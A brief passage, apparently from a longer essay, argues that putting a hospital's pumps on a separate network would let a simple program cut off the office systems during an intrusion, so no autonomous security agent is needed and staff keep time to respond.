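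The hospital might not need such an agent if its engineers put the pumps on a separate network. A simple program could then disconnect the offices while the pumps keep running, and staff could take their hour to deal with the intruder.
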